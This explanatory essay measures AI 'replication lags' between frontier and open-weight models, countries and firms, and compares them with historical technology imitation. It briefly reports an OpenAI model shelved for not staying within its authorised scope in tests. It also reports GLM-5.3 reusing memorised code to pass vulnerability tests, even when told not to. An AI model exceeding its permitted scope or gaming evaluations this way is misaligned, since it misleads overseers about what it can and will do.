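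AI has changed the amount of work done most visibly in software, but even there it has increased coding much more than releases or downloads. On GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, uploads of code changes rose 78 percent, from 213 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 380 million a year later, and new projects rose 45 percent. Microsoft calls software the clearest sign of AI's near-term economic impact, but an upload can contain anything from a corrected typo to a finished program, and AI agents upload often. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

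Few AI users rely on it heavily. Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index classes an average of 16 percent of surveyed workers worldwide as advanced users, compared with a quarter in the Philippines, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Microsoft study* (2026). The survey covered 20,000 people in ten countries who already used AI, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), so the share among all workers must be lower. The effect that workers perceived from AI was more than twice as strongly associated with organisational factors, such as culture and support from managers, as with their own attitudes and behaviour. This correlation is based on self-reports, but it fits the slow progress of firms, since redesigning jobs around AI takes an employer much longer than it takes a person to start using a chatbot. Microsoft cautions that the share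 of people using AI does not show how much a country gains from it.

### When developers hold a model back

ChatGPT could spread in days because OpenAI let almost anyone use it. Developers now restrict access to some of their strongest models, which adds a delay unrelated to a country's infrastructure or skills. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI took a similar approach to part of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, and said that only a small group of testers would have access to all of those capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

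Astra therefore has more than one adoption lag. OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so a company that wanted to use those functions to test its own network would have to wait. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it plans to widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Until it does, a country-level measure will miss most of the delay, because a country counts as an adopter once it has a single approved tester.

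Restrictions also make the date of invention harder to determine. OpenAI warned about the unreleased Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August, so the model existed at least 27 days before customers began to receive it. Lags measured from the release date leave out this wait. The delay can be indefinite. OpenAI shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

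One developer's caution delays adoption only while no rival offers the same capability more freely. How long that takes depends on the replication lag.

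## How the frontier replication lag is measured

A replication lag belongs to a particular level of capability, so measuring one takes a test and two dates. Let s be a score on the test. Let T_L(s) be the first date on which the leader has a model that scores s or more, and T_F(s) the same date for the follower. The frontier replication lag at level s is

L(s) = T_F(s) − T_L(s)

If the leader first scores 60 percent in January and the follower does so in June, the lag at 60 percent is five months. The lag at 80 percent may be shorter or much longer.

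Most published figures treat the best closed model at each date as the leader, whoever made it, and the best open-weight model as the follower. People can use closed models only through a service that the developer controls. Because these figures compare two groups of models, they are a poor guide to any single company. The lag between two countries, or between two leading firms, can be quite different.

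### Looking back and looking forward

Researchers can count the lag from either end. For the backward lag on date t, they take the follower's best score so far, f(t), and find out how long ago the leader first had it:

B(t) = t − T_L(f(t))

For the forward lag, they take the leader's best score, ℓ(t), and wait to see how long the follower needs to match it:

F(t) = T_F(ℓ(t)) − t

Anyone with the scores can work out the backward lag on the day itself. The forward lag stays unknown until the follower catches up.

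The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In the scores published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6. The first model in this data with at least that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore had a backward lag of 153 days, or about five months, on the day of its release.

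That calculation uses the level 151.6 and no higher level. Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in the table on 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's analysis. By then, closed models had reached at least six higher levels that no open-weight model had matched.

| First model to reach the level | Release date | ECI | Wait so far on 28 May 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 6.3 |
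| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 1.1 |

The backward lag excludes these waits because none of them is over. The wait for Gemini 3 Pro's score to be matched had already lasted longer than the five months between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Using only completed waits therefore tends to underestimate the lag, as estimating hospital stays only from discharged patients would.

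Forecasters usually want the forward lag but often use the backward lag instead. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the finding that Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier to predict that China will have today's most powerful American capabilities in about six months. This assumes that the two lags are equal, so the prediction fails if the leader has just made an unusually large jump or the follower has lost something it relied on.

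### Four months or six

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023, with a capability gap of about 7 ECI points. In its May 2026 analysis, which covers the period since January 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11).

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes almost seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

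For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and looks for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it repeatedly draws random samples from all the benchmark results, with replacement, and recalculates every model's ECI from each sample. If the open-weight model beats a former frontier model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up with that model.

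If Epoch AI draws 1,000 samples and Kimi K2.6 is ahead of GPT-5.2 in 80 of them, Kimi K2.6 counts as matching GPT-5.2, even though its score is two points lower. GPT-5.2 was released on 11 December 2025, so the lag on Kimi K2.6's release day falls from five months to at most 4.3 months.

This rule can only shorten the measured lag, and it shortens it more when the index is noisier. An index that barely distinguished between models would give almost no lag. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months agrees well with the gap in points, since the lower end of the confidence interval is 7 points, which take six months to gain at the current rate. It is also the better estimate of how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score, while four months is the part of the lag that can't be attributed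 to benchmark noise.

The October 2025 figures are harder to reconcile. A gap of 7 points and a lag of three months would mean that the frontier rises by 28 points a year, which is twice the rate since September 2024. It is also more than four times the 6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning, the only kind available for the first 20 months of the period. A similar allowance for uncertainty might explain part of the mismatch, but the trend in the index does not.

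The change from three months to four is also too small to show that open-weight models were falling behind, because the averages cover periods of very different length and scores change between editions of the index. For example, the July 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 134.8 in the October 2025 table. A closed model first reached that level in September 2024, so the lag is ten months. In the May 2026 table, the same version scores 140.6. OpenAI's o1 first reached that level in December 2024, so the lag is less than seven months.

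The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Kimi K2.6 was released, it was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. By the same method, it was 6.3 months behind on 28 May, although neither model had changed. An average over every day includes periods when the open-weight frontier doesn't advance, which an average over release days leaves out.

### One model, several lags

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), measures the lag only on the days when open-weight models are released. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Only the 23 of 324 open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model are counted. In June 2026 the best of them was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 51. It matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4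 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

The choice of index can change the measured lag by months. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb estimated that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind the frontier. In the October 2025 edition of the ECI, DeepSeek V3 scores more than 5 points higher than Claude 3 Opus, and its lag is about three and a half months. The estimates probably differ in part because the Artificial Analysis index relies on benchmarks hard enough for today's models. Weak older models all score near the bottom, where their order is noisy, as yaroslavvb notes.

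The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks range from ones suitable for a technically minded novice to expert-level ones, and each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

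AISI also had the models carry out complete attacks on simulated computer networks. One network requires a sequence of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

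The US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models on a measure that combines several fields, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Such comparisons score models in points, and 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI. A model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so with 400 more points its odds would be 10 to 1 and it would solve about 91 percent.

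The table shows the lags in months for two models on these tests.

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Short hacking tasks | Simulated networks | CAISI's combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 | 5 | 7 or more | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 | 4 | almost 7 | – |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's longest lag is almost four times its shortest. The model did best on a public index of standard benchmarks and worse on government-run tests. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern more weakly. In AISI's tests, both models were further behind on tasks that required a long sequence of steps.

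Later figures are mostly at the upper end of this range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on a version of the ECI for cyber tasks in October 2026. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best scores on that test had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so a seven-month lag corresponds to a large difference in performance.

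Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, describes Epoch AI's finding on cyber tasks as a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This confuses the time since closed models had GLM-5.3's score, which Epoch AI measured, with the time until an open-weight model matches Opus 5.5, which is still unknown. The article also reports that Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September, and that the lag could grow to nine months. By then the best closed model had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47, a gap of 18 points, up from 9 in June. Some of the increase comes from a change in the index's method, because Artificial Analysis had since added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

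AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Measuring that time requires a forward lag, but AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a backward lag. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

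### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can train on very similar ones on purpose. The organisation that runs a private benchmark keeps its questions secret. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. An index that needs wide coverage by public benchmarks, as the ECI does, would then make the lag look too short.

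Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that developers now do much of their training in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic marking, such as a broken program that the model has to repair. If someone can build an environment that resembles one of the roughly ten tests in the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers can train in it and keep up on that test. Lambert thinks they concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than American developers do because they want to appear close behind. Open-weight models are very far behind on two benchmarks he names, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. But he rejects overfitting as the explanation for their success, and points to many obscure benchmarks on which they are unexpectedly strong.

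Contamination affects closed models as well. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when explicitly told not to. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code. If both groups gain equally from this, their scores are too high but the lag between them could still be about right. Reviewing GLM-5.3 alone cannot establish whether one group gains more.

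New tests do not always favour closed models. The Israeli company A Security generated web applications with planted weaknesses for its test, so no model could have seen them before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the weaknesses in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run and was the only model to find every weakness at least once over three runs. The best of five closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86 percent per run. This is good evidence that open-weight models can do well on tests they have not trained for. It is weaker evidence about the lag, because the closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic. An open-weight model's results also depend on the company hosting it. A Security settled on one host for DeepSeek after earlier runs through another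 went badly.

A model can match the frontier on one skill and be far behind on a closely related one. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78. In a six-hour test of the same kind, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. A forecaster with only the CyberGym scores would conclude that there was no lag. When three models from different developers score within one point of one another, they may be equally capable, or the test may no longer distinguish them.

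### Models that developers have not released

A lag calculated from release dates is correct only if leader and follower wait equally long to release what they have. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model for a time h_L before releasing it, and the follower keeps its own for h_F. Then

measured lag = true lag + h_F − h_L

If the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and the follower finishes an equally capable one in September and releases it immediately, the true lag is eight months but the lag between releases is four. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as a second reason its estimate may be too low, since the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

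The error is at least 27 days for GPT-6 Astra and has no limit for a model that its developer never releases. Followers also hold models back, which makes the measured lag too long. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Longer holding times could make the published lag understate the true lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a scenario in which American developers hold each new model for an extra six months to test its safety. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind when this begins. If they learn mainly from released American models, they will learn each lesson six months later, so the true lag grows to twelve months while the published lag stays at six. If they learn nothing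 from released models, the true lag stays at six months and the published lag falls to zero. In both cases the published lag is six months too short, and an observer who knew only the release dates could not tell how far behind the Chinese developers were.

### Three ways to match a leader

A follower can train an equal model independently, use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), or obtain the leader's weights. These methods differ greatly in what they require and in what the follower can do afterwards.

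Independent training requires computing power, data and people who know how to use them. The computing power required falls as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scores 148.2, with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many, for Grok 4, which scores 147.4 and came out six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, and Grok 4 used a lot of computing power for its score, since the estimate for GPT-5 is less than a seventh as large. Even so, a follower with a small fraction of the leader's computing power can evidently match last year's frontier.

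Experience helps a developer keep pace with the frontier. The simplest explanation for Z.ai's pace, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), is that the company is very good at its work. A group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021 and a much larger version in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But few followers are fully independent. Lambert describes how the leading American developers pay high prices for new training environments, which fast followers buy later at a steep discount. A follower that does this copies the leader's spending decisions, even if it never uses the leader's models.

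To distill a stronger model, a follower needs access to it, which may cost no more than an ordinary paid account, and a reasonably capable model of its own to start from. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This saves it much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. Distillation can begin only once the leader's model is available, so a follower that relies on distillation alone will always lag somewhat. The leader can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning or cutting off accounts that seem to be harvesting answers.

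The extent to which Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. It is hard to test how much of the progress came from distillation, because a distilled model and an independently trained one can have the same score.

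ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. The difference of about seven months includes the effects of distillation, cheaper training environments, methods that American developers have already shown to work, published research, and theft. ChinaTalk calls all of this drafting, after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Wilkins similarly asked what would remain without the help of foreign technicians. No benchmark can directly measure the lag of 13 to 14 months, since it assumes that China cannot learn from the leader's models.

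Obtaining the weights requires the least skill. A thief needs a way into the developer's systems and enough computers to run the model, and has the full capability as soon as the copy is complete. The replication lag could then be days, but benchmarks would not reveal it, because a thief has no reason to submit the model for testing. When a developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6, anyone who downloads them has the same capability as the developer the same day. AISI points out that developers cannot recall such copies or keep others from removing the safeguards.

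A person who downloads a model can use and adapt it but may not know how to train a better one. Their position is much closer to Japan's when it ran imported British locomotives than to Japan's after the Kobe works had built one. The open-weight lag therefore suits questions about when a dangerous capability will be widely available. It is less useful for judging who could keep advancing if the leader stopped publishing or selling access, because only the developer of the open-weight model has shown any ability to train one.

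In late 2026, followers had less access to computing power and distillation, both of which they rely on. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese companies, and reduced access to chips has allegedly delayed Z.ai's releases. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling because American developers hide their models' reasoning. The suggestion that the lag could grow to nine months is based on these reports, which Tom's Hardware collected. If it does grow, the benchmarks will not show whether chips or distillation was the cause, because both restrictions tightened within a few months of each other.

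## Why countries and firms give different lags

Most published replication lags compare groups of developers, such as the makers of open-weight models and the makers of closed ones. The size of the lag depends partly on who belongs to each group, so researchers have to choose a unit of analysis, which for AI is usually the firm or the country. The same events can give a lag of weeks for firms and months for countries.

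### The fastest laboratory and all the users

Suppose country A has two AI firms, A1 and A2, and country B has one, B1. A1 reaches a score of 60 on a test on 5 January, A2 reaches it on 2 February and B1 on 5 August. The replication lag between the top two firms is four weeks. The lag between the two countries is seven months, because it is measured between the first firm in each country to reach the score.

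If T_i(s) is the date on which laboratory i first reaches score s, a country's date is the earliest among its laboratories:

T_country(s) = min T_i(s), over all laboratories i in the country

A2 has no effect on country A's date as long as A1 is ahead. If A2 shut down in January, the lag between the countries would still be seven months, but the lag between the top two firms would grow from four weeks to seven months. If A2 moved to country B instead, the lag between the countries would fall from seven months to four weeks, although no laboratory had improved.

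The lag between the top two firms cannot be longer than the lag between the top two countries. The fastest laboratory in the second country is one of the leading laboratory's rivals, so the leader's closest rival is at least as fast. The two lags are equal only when the second-fastest laboratory is in another country.

A country with many laboratories tends to have a short replication lag even if none of them is especially good. If each laboratory takes 24 months on average to match a foreign model, and these times are independent and exponentially distributed, the first of n laboratories will match it in 24/n months on average, or 6 months for a country with four. Real laboratories in the same country share chip supplies, staff and published methods, so their delays are not independent and extra laboratories shorten the lag by less than this.

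Slow adopters affect adoption data, whereas a slow laboratory has no effect on its country's replication lag. Growth economists estimate adoption dates from national totals, which rise with every user, and surveys of AI use report shares of people or firms, which every non-user lowers.

By the strict definition, a country's adoption lag ends with its first user, so it is also a minimum. Suppose country B has 1,000 firms. Five of them start using A1's model on the day it goes on sale, and the 500th starts three years later. Country B's adoption lag is zero, but its median firm's is three years. That makes four different lags for the same model: zero, four weeks, seven months and three years.

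### Country lags in AI

According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), only seven countries had a model among the top 200 in 2025: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. China was less than six months behind the United States, and Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind.

By this standard, no replication lag can be calculated for any other country, because none has a laboratory on the list. Many of these countries use AI heavily. Microsoft put the share of AI users at 45.3 percent in Norway and 41.7 percent in Ireland, and neither country had a model in the top 200. An average replication lag would cover at most seven countries, all with an AI industry, while the 41-year average adoption lag comes from data on 139 countries.

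Epoch AI found a somewhat longer lag for China, averaging 7 months since 2023 and ranging from 4 to 14. It used the same day-by-day comparison as for open-weight models, but treated scores within one ECI point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Microsoft's figure describes China's position in 2025 and leaves out that period, so the two figures can both be right. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so China's lag resembles the lag of open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated at an average of 4 months in early 2026.

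The replication lag for a single level of capability can differ greatly between countries and firms. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The American company xAI matched its ECI score 12 weeks later with Grok 4, released on 9 July. In Epoch AI's analysis, no Chinese model released by 17 December had passed o3. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scores higher than o3 in a later edition of the index. China's lag at o3's level was therefore between eight and nine and a half months, about three times the lag between the two firms.

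China's lag is also shorter than that of some of its best-known laboratories. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 with a score of 149.7, a level that American models had reached at least eight and a half months earlier. On 20 April, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which was five months behind American models. An analyst who measured China's lag by DeepSeek alone would have overestimated it by more than three months.

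*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that European companies trailed the best American and Chinese models by 6 to 12 months. The estimate depends on one model, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral. It scored 75.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88. Few European developers are near the frontier, so one disappointing or delayed release by Mistral could lengthen the whole continent's lag. China's lag is less sensitive to a single release because several of its laboratories are close to the national best.

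Negele and colleagues exclude London-based Google DeepMind from their count of European models because it belongs to an American company. Epoch AI's data list its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If a laboratory counts toward the country where it is based, Britain's replication lag was zero in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in the ECI. If it counts toward its owner's country, the model belongs only to the United States, and Britain's lag lasts until a British-owned laboratory catches up. The choice might depend on whether the question is which government could regulate the laboratory or which country earns the profits.

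Historical comparisons with AI often use countries as well. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several strategic technology races between states, including those for the atomic bomb and satellites. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949 and Britain in October 1952, so the first replication lag was about four years. The Soviet Union launched a satellite in October 1957 and the United States followed in January 1958, less than four months later.

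The United States and the Soviet Union each ran one atomic bomb programme, so the lag between the countries was also the lag between their projects, as if country A in the three-laboratory example had only A1. The United States now has several AI companies near the frontier, so the Soviet delay is a poor guide to how long OpenAI can stay ahead of Google or Anthropic. It is a better guide to the lag between the United States and China, although Chinese developers can buy access to American models and study their behaviour, which Soviet scientists could not do with an American bomb.

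### How long a firm stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

GPT-4 led for 352 days until another firm's model overtook it, so its lead measures how long rivals needed to overtake OpenAI. The seven-week median doesn't measure this, because a leading model often loses its place to a newer model from the same firm. For example, o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, and GPT-5 led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro.

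By Epoch AI's scores, new models took the lead about a dozen times between June 2024 and mid-June 2026, but the lead passed from one firm to another only five times, because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has "changed hands" 17 times since February 2024, which wrongly suggests a change of firm each time.

The scores also let us calculate how long another firm took to reach each leading model's level. The table starts with GPT-5 and counts days from each model's release.

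| Leading model | Release date | Days until a better model | Days until another firm reached its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 103 (Google) |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 42 | 42 (Google) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 23 (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 56 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 28 | 70 (Anthropic) |
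| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 84 (Anthropic) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | none by mid-June | none by mid-June |

For the six completed leads, the median time until a better model appeared was six and a half weeks, and the median replication lag between firms was nine weeks. The medians differ because OpenAI sometimes replaced its own model before any other firm had caught up.

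Small differences in score have a large effect on these lags. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even when the confidence intervals overlap. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 0.3 points lower. If scores within one point counted as equal, as they do in Epoch AI's comparison of countries, the lag for GPT-5.3 Codex would be zero days instead of 70. In the May 2026 edition of the index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed GPT-5.3 Codex after 14 days, but in the June edition it scores slightly lower.

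A firm can stay in the lead for much longer than its rivals need to match any one of its models. OpenAI led for 216 days, from the release of o3 on 16 April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November. It retook the lead on 11 December and still held it in mid-June 2026, more than six months later. This is possible in Posner's model, where a leader that keeps innovating stays ahead even if its followers learn to make every product.

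A forecaster could therefore put the length of an AI firm's lead at seven weeks (the median time a model spends at the top), nine weeks (the median replication lag since GPT-5) or seven months (OpenAI's stay at the top in 2025). Nine weeks is the right figure for how long a rival needs to reproduce a given capability, although it is based on a small sample of six completed leads.

### What Mansfield meant by imitation

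In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1961) studied how quickly firms in the bituminous coal, steel, railway and brewing industries adopted twelve important innovations. These included the continuous mining machine and the continuous wide strip mill, which rolls steel into long sheets. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation. It generally took more than ten years after the first commercial use for all the major firms to do so, according to Mansfield's later summary in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

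These are adoption lags for firms. A steel company that installed a strip mill imitated another steel company that already had one, and it did not need to know how to build the mill. The sample covered only major firms, and Mansfield found that large firms tended to introduce innovations sooner than small ones, so the lag for firms of all sizes was probably longer.

In a 1981 study, Mansfield and his co-workers used "imitation" to mean developing and selling a rival version of a product. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. On average, imitation took about 70 percent as long as the original innovation and cost about 65 percent as much. The ratio of imitation time to innovation time varied widely, and for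 about half the products it was either below 0.4 or above 1.

Imitation time is measured from when the imitator begins its research, so it roughly matches the learning period in Posner's model and leaves out the time before the imitator reacts. The 70 percent figure is therefore not a replication lag. Mansfield's finding that rivals had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction is a better guide to that lag.

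A firm that hears about a rival's project early can start imitating it before the product is on sale. Using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield found in 1985 that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. These figures measure how quickly information spreads between firms, but a rival that knows how a product works may still need years to make one.

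A rough example combines the two studies. Suppose a firm takes five years to develop a product, and a rival learns of the decision to develop it after 18 months. If the rival starts immediately and needs 70 percent of five years, or three and a half years, it finishes at the same time as the innovator, and the replication lag is zero. In practice the rival would probably finish later, because some of the time that imitators save must come from studying the finished product, and many rivals wait to see whether a product sells before they copy it.

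All of these figures are for firms, so differences between firms and countries do not affect the comparison of adoption with replication. Half the firms in an industry had adopted an innovation after five to ten years, while rivals had reproduced more than half the successful patented products in under four years. The adoption lag was perhaps twice the replication lag, but the comparison is loose because Mansfield measured adoption in industries such as coal and steel, and replication in industries such as drugs and electronics.

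The studies are easy to confuse because Mansfield used "imitation" both for buying a new machine and for copying a rival's product. His "rate of imitation" figures of five to ten years are for firms buying equipment. His figures for copying rival products are much more relevant to how quickly AI firms catch up with one another, although they come from industries where development was slower.

Mansfield also described how a technology can reach a new country without reaching a new firm, when a multinational transfers it to a foreign subsidiary. About 75 percent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, up from about 27 percent between 1960 and 1968. Such a transfer shortens the host country's adoption lag even if no other firm learns from it. Whether it also shortens the replication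 lag depends on whether a foreign-owned factory counts as the country's own. The same question arises for Google DeepMind in Britain.

### The personal computer and its clones

Comparing adoption by countries with replication by firms changes both the quantity and the unit, and for the personal computer the two lags differ by more than a decade. Comin and Hobijn estimated that the average country's adoption lag was 14 years, as did Fink and colleagues. IBM launched its PC in August 1981. Columbia Data Products, a small American company, announced a compatible computer about ten months later, in June 1982. Compaq, which became a much larger competitor, announced its own in November 1982.

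The clones came quickly because IBM had built the PC largely from parts that other firms could buy, including Intel's processor, and Microsoft could license its operating system to IBM's competitors. The main obstacle was the BIOS, the built-in program that connects the operating system to the hardware, because IBM held the copyright. Competitors wrote new programs that did the same job without copying IBM's code.

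The fourteen-year adoption lag is about 17 times as long as the ten-month replication lag, but less than half of this ratio comes from the difference between using a computer and making one. The adoption lag starts from 1973, eight years before IBM's launch. Measured from that launch in August 1981, the average country took about six years to adopt the personal computer, about seven times as long as Columbia Data Products took to make its own.

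The remaining difference still reflects both the type of lag and the choice between countries and firms, since it compares countries that used computers with a firm that made them. Both clone makers were American, so their dates do not show how long any other country took to make a compatible machine. Measuring that would require the date of the first foreign clone, and measuring the adoption lag of firms would require the date when the typical company bought its first personal computer.

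### Separating the quantity from the unit

The table has one figure for each combination of quantity and unit.

| | Country | Firm |
|---|---|---|
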